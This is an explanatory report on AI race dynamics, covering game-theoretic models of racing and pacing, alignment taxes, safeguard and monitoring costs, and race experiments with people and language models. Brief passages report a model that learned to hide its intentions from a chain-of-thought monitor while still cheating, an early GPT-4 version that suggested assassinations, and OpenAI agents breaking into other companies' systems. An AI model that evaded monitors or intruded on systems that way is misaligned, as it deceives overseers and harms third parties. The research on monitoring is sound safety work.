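Whether firms slow down depends on how far above the threshold they start. At a hazard of 9%, two level firms will wait for safety research only if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed progress above it. If they are further above it, they race even under the pacing strategy, because the pause would last more than 15 months and the danger would continue throughout. Fear that could keep firms at the threshold may therefore be too weak to bring them back to it. This is a serious limitation if, as many supporters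 of pacing believe, safety research is already behind.

### Does faster safety research end the race?

Faster safety research favours pacing in the model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a 9% hazard.

The result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. Racing firms move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. As g approaches 1, they gain less by racing, but they also take longer to reach a high hazard, so racing can remain an equilibrium.

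Suppose each year of progress beyond the threshold adds three percentage points to the example's yearly hazard. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria when safety research moves at half speed, and racing is still an equilibrium when it moves at 99% of full speed. The race is then much less dangerous at first, but the firms keep moving further past the threshold and a disaster eventually happens. They still have to coordinate on pacing to avoid it.

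The firms in the model also cannot spend money to raise g. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, and the model doesn't show whether they would pay for enough of it.

### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only at deployment, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk.

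A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing but cannot exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap if the first firm keeps racing. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to about six years at a 9% hazard but only about ten and a half months at 6%, and the longest tolerable lag falls to zero as the hazard approaches 5%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a lead isn't worth the danger even if the rival never finds out. Outside inspectors could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models.

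### Is winning worth anything?

Other writers reach a similar conclusion by questioning the value of winning. Most of them discuss countries racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Their arguments depend on different beliefs about the danger and what the winner gets.

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would have to arrive suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack data centres before the project was finished. A sudden jump would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of a system stronger than any army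 could be fatal. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could seize power at home.

The argument assumes that winning would be decisive, but it doesn't depend on a particular estimate of how likely AI is to escape control. If ASI brought only gradual gains, a rival would have less reason to attack, but the winner would also gain less by being first.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But they also describe a case in which a state still races. It expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it races, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers these two outcomes equally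 bad, so an agreement would have to reduce the risk of the rival building ASI to below 10% before holding back made sense.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) makes the stronger claim that this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. Tegmark expects people to build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it. If so, the winner gets nothing of value, however much military power a controlled system would bring. Someone who thinks control will probably succeed can reject this argument. Others may reject it for a different reason, as a reader's comment on the essay shows. They fear lasting authoritarian rule more than loss of control, and would accept a considerable risk to prevent a rival's victory.

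*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for when the danger outweighs the prize. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning with a controlled AI, and D the harm of losing control. If its rival holds back, a player gets (1 − q)W − qD by building AI and 0 by not building it, so holding back is better when q is above W / (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below the threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it.

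The harm of losing to a rival, which advocates of racing often stress, does not appear in this formula. It affects only how much a player must trust its rival to hold back once the game is a stag hunt. In that game, a player that expects its rival to build AI always does better by building it too. With q = 20%, W = 1 and D = 9, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a player does better by holding back when it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, the required chance rises to 62%.

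### When would a country pause alone?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which holding back can be the best choice even against a racing rival. Two states each choose whether to race to ASI or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage over the loser, up to 1 when the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

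Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage W | Chance that a racer beats a pausing rival | Both race | Either outcome | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82% | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 68% | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

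A government that considers a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as a safe victory is good would pause in all three rows, even if it didn't trust its rival at all. This threshold is lower when the prize is smaller or the result of the race depends more on luck.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win 88% of races in which both states made the same choice, W is 1, C is 3, and luck matters as little as in the first row. The leader then pauses no matter what its rival does. But the weaker state races, because cutting corners gives it a much better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

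A state would probably lose more by pausing than the model assumes. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, so the delay doesn't reduce the payoff. A state that pauses also keeps an 18% chance of beating an equally capable state that races. A real moratorium might postpone the benefits for decades, and a state that stopped development completely would have no chance of winning.

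Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, the public and governments have grown more worried since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But the model's result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the prize, and progress in AI can make the prize look larger too. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment even though they acknowledge it could end in catastrophe. Tan models the race as a preemption game, where each player wants to move first, and so finds reasons for racing despite the danger.

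### What if the firms disagree about the danger?

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the hazard rate and can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers know neither.

Suppose that in the earlier example, one firm believes the hazard is 3% a year and the other believes it is 12%. They start level on the threshold. The first firm expects at least 4.35 years of profit from racing, whatever its rival does, and only 4 from pacing, so it will not keep pacing. If the first firm races, the second cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the faster firm. Slowing down would only lose it business, so it races too, although it believes the race will probably destroy them both.

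One sufficiently optimistic developer can start a race that all the others fear. The heads of the leading companies seem to differ about how large the risk is. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put it at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". The essay concludes that they take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to make sense. But if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who privately puts the risk at 5% is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

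### How much trust does stopping require?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that each fear the other may be irrational and never stop. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. The danger is high enough that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. When the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

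Faster news doesn't always help. In one of their examples, with time again in years, an endless race would bring disaster after one year on average. Suppose that each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

- With an average delay of three years, the firms can agree to stop at the same time. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
- With a delay of one year, waiting for proof is safer, so each firm waits for the other to stop first. Neither stops, and the race ends in disaster.
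- With a delay of six months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will find out and follow soon enough.

This example requires little trust because the danger is so extreme. When the danger is lower, stopping alone is a worse gamble. If news of a stop travels too slowly, two firms both known to be rational may race forever, since neither expects the other to notice in time.

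### More than two firms

Some of the reasoning extends to larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh explain that if every firm sees immediately when another stops, each firm that stops can expect the next to follow, until the last one has no reason to continue alone. This also requires every firm to understand the others' decisions.

Trust is harder to establish in a larger group if one racer is enough to cause a disaster. With one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, a firm can be 90% sure of a safe outcome. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all hold back is only 59%.

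Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that shared danger may not stop a race. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. The firms choose only once, so they cannot slow down in response to one another as they can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

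### Safe enough for profits

Even perfect coordination between firms may leave everyone else in danger. In the earlier example, two firms that face a hazard of 4% a year will race, because racing is worth 4.17 years of profit to each firm, compared with 4 for pacing. For that gain, they accept a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they counted any of society's losses, but in their model firms count only the profits that a disaster would destroy.

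In the July model, a firm will accept up to a 20% chance of losing everything during a year if that year of progress would permanently raise its profit by 20%. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with the exponential profit formula and instant information, both firms keep going until the hazard reaches exactly this level. A monopolist would stop at the same point, so removing competition would not help.

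Firms can also cooperate in taking risks. For some values in the middle region of the September model, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Each firm lets its rival pull ahead because its own turn will come. Both earn more than they would by pacing along the threshold, but they repeatedly expose themselves and everyone else to the risk of disaster.

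Judging by what people pay for safety elsewhere, those outside the companies would accept far less risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per person. If the disaster in the example killed everyone, the firms would be imposing four times that risk every year in return for a 4% increase in the value of their business.

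## Does it help if the safety mechanism is commercially viable?

Safety work that pays for itself might seem to remove the problem. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some safety mechanisms cost a developer little or make its product better.
2. A developer that seeks profit will adopt such a mechanism without outside pressure.
3. Systems are safe once their developers have adopted the mechanism.
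4. Developers therefore need no agreements or laws to keep their systems safe.

The history of language models supports the claim that commercially viable safety mechanisms exist and that companies adopt them. The inference that adoption leads to safety is much weaker, because a company that adopts a mechanism still has to choose its setting.

### The alignment tax

Whether a safety mechanism is commercially viable depends on its alignment tax, which is what the developer gives up to make a system safer. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version. If safety takes away everything useful about a system, the developer has to choose between an unsafe system and none. For the cases in between, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between developers being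 willing to accept the tax and research reducing it. The commercial argument relies on reducing it. In the best case the tax becomes negative, meaning the safer system is also the better product.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, separates three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- Performance tax: the safer model does worse at something customers want. Leike measures this by the extra computing power needed to catch up. If the safer model has to write two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%.
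- Development tax: the company pays for researchers, computing power and people who rate the model's answers.
- Time-to-deployment tax: the company has a capable model but must wait until it is safe enough to release.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax may be too much in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people went on to use the competitors. The products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

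### InstructGPT

The best-known negative tax comes from InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI made by retraining its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of retraining. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the first model was trained to write answers that the second one scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

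The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it was not clearly less biased.

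InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material into InstructGPT's training removed most of this loss. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because developers might not adopt a method with a high tax. The other taxes were moderate. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 had. The first round of alignment training took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data.

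### The cost of safeguards and monitoring since 2025

Some safeguards now require much less computation. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more computation. The whole system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If that generation's overhead matched the 2025 version's, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

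Other measurements concern the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A person or another model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives it as an example of a design choice that makes models both perform better and easier to oversee. But the performance benefit may not last, because future agents might have to work more slowly to keep their reasoning legible.

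OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power, however, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

A developer may also have to give up some training. *CoT Monitoring* describes experiments in which a model was rewarded for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much taught it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. OpenAI now aims to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning, so it gives up any gains the training would have brought.

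Legible reasoning can also begin as a by-product of training and later become a commercial disadvantage. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor without special effort. But allowing longer texts during training may reduce this benefit even when it improves performance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models which reason in internal numbers instead of words would be harder to oversee. If such a model worked better or cost less, a company that kept legible reasoning would be giving up performance or money.

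### The best case for relying on the market

InstructGPT suggests that people sometimes pay for limits on what an AI does. The original GPT-3 could produce a wider range of text, but much of it was useless to someone who wanted a question answered. Retraining narrowed the range and made the product more valuable. Similarly, nobody would buy a warehouse robot that damages most of the goods it handles or a self-driving car that often crashes.

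Limits also cost developers little revenue when they rule out abilities that nobody wants to buy. No customer today needs an AI that plans a billion years ahead, so a company loses almost nothing by preventing such plans. This argument is weaker for limits on shorter plans. An agent that can plan a month ahead is more useful than one that can plan a day ahead, and one that can plan a year ahead may be more useful still. Somewhere in that range, customers' demand for longer plans may conflict with everyone else's safety.

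In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most ambitious version of the case. He explains that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Companies would then compete on safety, in a "race to the top". If customers reward the careful company, its rivals have to become more careful too. Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies gives this idea some support, because competition in the model increases spending on preventing everyday errors.

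A race to the top can happen even if no company cares about outsiders, but only if customers reward the kind of safety that protects outsiders.

### The most profitable setting

Even a mechanism that improves the product has a most profitable setting, and a company that seeks profit will stop there. Consider an invented company that rents out AI agents. A checker can review an agent's actions before they take effect, and the company chooses the share of actions, m, to review. Its yearly profit in billions of dollars is

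profit = 10 + 12m − 15m²

The term 12m is what customers pay for fewer everyday errors, and 15m² is the cost of the computing power the reviews use and the delay they cause. The profit already includes a deduction for what the company itself might lose in a disaster.

Without reviews, the chance of a disaster is 1.6% a year, and it halves with each additional 10% of actions reviewed. A disaster would cause $10 trillion of external harm. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

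| Actions reviewed | Profit | Chance of disaster | Average external harm | Profit minus external harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 1.6% | 160 | −150 |
| 20% | 11.8 | 0.4% | 40 | −28.2 |
| 40% | 12.4 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 11.8 | 0.025% | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 70% | 11.05 | 0.013% | 1.25 | 9.8 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 0.006% | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 0.002% | 0.2 | 6.8 |

The company's profit peaks when it reviews 40% of actions. Reviewing about 70% is best for the company and outsiders combined, and it cuts the chance of disaster to an eighth of what it is at 40%. Even that setting may not be safe, because some of the people exposed might not accept the remaining risk.

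The company would earn $1.05 billion more by reviewing 70% of actions than by reviewing none. By the usual measure, the alignment tax at 70% is therefore negative. But the company would earn another $1.35 billion by going back to 40%. A selfish company would compare the safe setting with the most profitable one. The owner of Holtman's agent faces the same choice, since the owner can install all three interlocks and still set the limits too high.

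Competition can change the most profitable share. If customers leave for faster agents and the cost of reviews rises from 15m² to 20m², that share falls to 30% and the chance of disaster doubles to 0.2%.

Cheaper reviews have the opposite effect. If their cost falls by half, to 7.5m², the company does best by reviewing 80% of actions. The best share for everyone is about 92%, but moving there would be worth less than $0.3 billion a year overall. The commercial argument almost works in this case, but it needs a mechanism so cheap that the company would provide nearly all the protection against disaster just to avoid the ordinary errors that customers dislike.

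Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a real setting of this kind in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained an OpenAI model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. Another model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for readability and for how many of the necessary steps it included. On difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

Anwar and colleagues then retrained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its answers. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings. On a mathematics test, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The method limits how far the retrained model may depart from the original. Loosening that limit recovered more of the score on two of the three tests but gave up more of the savings.

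The retraining makes reasoning that a monitor can follow cheaper, so a company might adopt it. The company would still have to decide how much money to give up for such reasoning, which its customers might never read.

### What customers can see

Customers learn about everyday errors quickly. If one agent makes mistakes in 2% of tasks and another in 4%, a customer who gives each of them 1,000 tasks will see about 20 mistakes from the first and 40 from the second, which is enough to tell them apart.

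The risk of rare disasters is harder to judge from a company's record. If one company has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1% chance, their chances of getting through five years without one are 99.5% and 95%. Both will probably have clean records, although one is ten times as dangerous. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that AI developers have a similar problem. They learn quickly from users and standard tests whether a model has become more useful, but the largest risks may depend on unusual circumstances that don't come up during development.

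Guest and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", where a company does work mainly to appear safe. This can be cheaper than reducing risk, and it is harder to spot because the same work can make a product both more useful and safer. For example, a company that fixes embarrassing chatbot errors has improved its product, but customers may wrongly conclude that it has also made a disaster less likely.

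Even a real improvement in reliability may not make people safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a system can do harm however high its AUC, a common score for how well a classifier separates two groups. A more accurate face classifier, for instance, makes fewer mistakes but also makes automated surveillance more effective.

InstructGPT had a related flaw. Because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when users told it to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. A tester who pretended to be a radical opponent of AI got it to suggest assassinating leaders in the field. OpenAI did not release that version,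 but a customer who wanted such help would have considered it the better product, and the victims would have had no part in the sale.

### Safety gains spent on speed

The calculation with cheaper reviews assumed that the agents stayed the same, but a company might use the improvement to give them more power. Similarly, drivers who feel protected by a seat belt may drive a little faster, which economists call risk compensation. It usually cancels only part of a safety device's benefit.

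Competition can make the effect stronger. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* why they may not. After a breakthrough, a system with the same performance is safer than before, but companies can also get more performance for the same risk. Those that want to beat a rival may choose the extra performance, which in some cases cancels the whole safety gain.

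A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Let p be the performance of a system, K the quality of safety knowledge, and p/K the chance that the system causes a disaster. A company earns p if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. On average it earns p(1 − p/K), which is highest when p is half of K. The chance of disaster is then 50%, though that exact figure is a result of the simple formula. If safety knowledge doubles, the company doubles its performance and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

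Now suppose nobody can yet build a system with performance above 100. The table compares this company with one in a more competitive market, where doubling performance quadruples earnings.

| Safety knowledge K | Performance, ordinary market | Risk | Performance, fierce market | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 67 | 67% |
| 150 | 75 | 50% | 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
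| 400 | 100 | 25% | 100 | 25% |

Safety research does not reduce the risk until the company reaches the limit of performance, but every improvement after that does. The company in the fierce market reaches the limit sooner, so it gets safer when K rises from 150 to 200, while the other company does not. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the full model that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance as far as they can.

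In the full model, a safety breakthrough can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also has a fixed limit on performance, whereas in AI the limit keeps moving, which gives companies new opportunities to trade safety gains for performance.

Safety may also become more expensive as systems improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this with two numbers: α, which measures how much safety improves with more computing power, and θ, which measures how much safety falls as performance rises. If both are 0.5, a developer that doubles performance must also double the computing power it uses for safety to stay equally safe. A safety cost that was small for one generation of models may therefore be large for the next.

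Profitable safety work can also speed up development more directly. Guest and colleagues note that RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it. OpenAI could then spend the extra income on training more capable models.

A safety improvement can also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 billion and bring society $500 billion in benefits, including the developer's share. A disaster would cost the developer $1 trillion and society $50 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. At 20%, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory and outsiders are safe. If research lowers the chance to 5%, the developer releases it, and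 society gets $500 billion in benefits at an expected cost of $2.5 trillion. Further research could bring the chance below 1%, but the developer has no selfish reason to wait.

Guest and colleagues still expect safety research to be very beneficial overall, because they think governments and others can manage these problems well enough. A developer may also use some of its gains to become safer. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, better capabilities can increase what a developer is willing to spend on safety, if each further improvement in capability is worth less to it than the one before. But in a close race, the latest improvement may be worth the most, because it decides who is ahead.

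### One careless company

The commercial argument also works only if every dangerous developer finds safety profitable. Suppose five companies rent out agents like those in the earlier example. Four review 70% of actions, and the fifth reviews none. The four together have about a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the fifth has a 1.6% chance, so almost all the danger would remain even if the four made their agents perfectly safe.

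The fifth company would earn more by reviewing some actions, but it may not know that. It may also serve customers who want cheap agents and don't mind errors. A malicious group that uses its own AI has no customers to satisfy. By 2023, anyone who could download a model could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars, according to research that Guest and colleagues cite.

Amodei still hopes to encourage a race to the top, but he now also wants companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he urged every leading developer to respond as if the OpenAI incident had been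 its own. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei presents both this promise and the proposed agreement as part of the effort to encourage a race to the top.

### What a low tax makes possible

A cheap safety mechanism does protect people, because a company will use it up to the most profitable setting. In the example with agents, the company cuts the chance of disaster from 1.6% to 0.1% without any rule requiring it.

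Commercial viability also makes further safety improvements inexpensive. Profit changes little near its peak, so raising the share of actions reviewed from 40% to 50% costs the company only $0.15 billion a year. That step halves the chance of disaster and saves outsiders $5 billion a year on average. A modest minimum standard could therefore do a lot of good without giving companies much reason to resist it. Redwood Research considers the cost to the company an important predictor of whether a safety demand is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one.

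Companies are also more likely to obey a rule that costs them little. If a rule requires a company to review 70% of actions, the company can gain an extra $1.35 billion a year by secretly reviewing only 40%. With a $5 billion fine, inspectors would need at least a 27% chance of catching it each year to make cheating unprofitable. If reviews cost half as much and the rule requires 92%, the company gains about $0.11 billion a year by cheating, and a yearly chance of just over 2% of catching it is enough.

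If a better safety mechanism lets a careful developer keep up with a rival that rushes, companies can also reach agreements more easily. They gain less by rushing, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

An inspector has to be able to tell which setting a company is using. A mechanism with a setting that outsiders can check may therefore protect them better than one with a setting that only the company can see, even if it costs the company somewhat more.

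## What have people and companies done when safety cost them speed?

In the models described so far, developers choose whatever benefits them most. Real people may be more careful because they worry about others, or less careful because they hate to lose. Two studies published in 2026 examined how people and language models behave in a simple race. The leading AI companies also faced several choices between safety and speed that year.

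### People in an idealised race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. The rules were as follows:

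- Progress: a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.
- Round earnings: two safe players earn 1 point each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- Length: the race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20% chance of ending.
- Prize: the player who is ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
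- Setback: a player who wins or ties may lose all its earnings. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, players do badly in an all-out race, but a player gains by being slightly less careful than its rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe get 27 each on average. But a player who chooses unsafe once, against a rival who never does, gets about 103 points on average, because it wins the whole prize and has only a 7% chance of losing it.

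After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%. When it was 60%, they did so 56% of the time, and the rate was the same at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group only after seeing how the first players behaved. They had registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. They had also expected a person's general appetite for risk to matter, but people who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose the unsafe option more often.

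This recklessness lowered the players' scores. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who each choose unsafe in half the rounds get about 35 points on average, compared with 59 if they are always safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other explanations. The clearest pattern was that players reacted to each other. If a player had just chosen safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe next, an unsafe choice by the rival raised that chance to about 65%. This estimate is also uncertain, because in another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

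The finding in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, falling one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048; the usual cutoff is 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to tell whether players' positions influenced their choices or resulted from them.

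### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the 340 people. Several models were small, inexpensive versions. The table shows how often each chose unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
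| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it responded much less to its rival's previous move. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%. Individual people also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. Human games appeared in all eleven, while nearly all the games of the two Claude models fell into two.

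A short instruction could greatly change how often a model made unsafe choices. Pham and colleagues told some models what attitude to risk the executive they played had, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A model may also give a valid answer without following how the game works. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the average payoff of a choice only 17% of the time. They also renamed the two choices P and Q and presented the same game with different stories. Changing the story shifted the share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe.

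The percentages in the table therefore describe how particular models responded to particular prompts. They are poor evidence of how careful a model would be if a company let it make real decisions about safety.

### From players to companies

The human experiment gives some support to the concern that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors. It also suggests that a larger personal loss doesn't reliably make people more careful, which weakens any argument that developers will hold back because a disaster would ruin them.

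The experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round, so a player might have chosen them for the money alone. A comparison group offered the same payments without a rival would have helped separate the two motives.

Companies differ from the players in ways that could make them either more or less careful. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while a disaster caused by an AI company could hurt millions of people. Some executives would hold back for that reason, and others would take more risk because they would bear only part of the harm. The players could not negotiate, and they had no employees who might resign, no regulators and no reputation to protect. They played for about twenty minutes and could win only a few pounds.

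The game also labels one button "unsafe", but an executive who cuts a month of testing may believe the shorter test is good enough.

### Promises before the summer of 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies publicly promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect them from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

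These promises let the companies choose their own safety settings. The White House commitments required testing but set no minimum length, so a company could cut its tests from months to days without breaking its commitment. Under the Seoul commitments, companies chose their own risk thresholds. Neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking them.

Some companies also made their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with these conditions, the least careful company can influence how careful OpenAI is.

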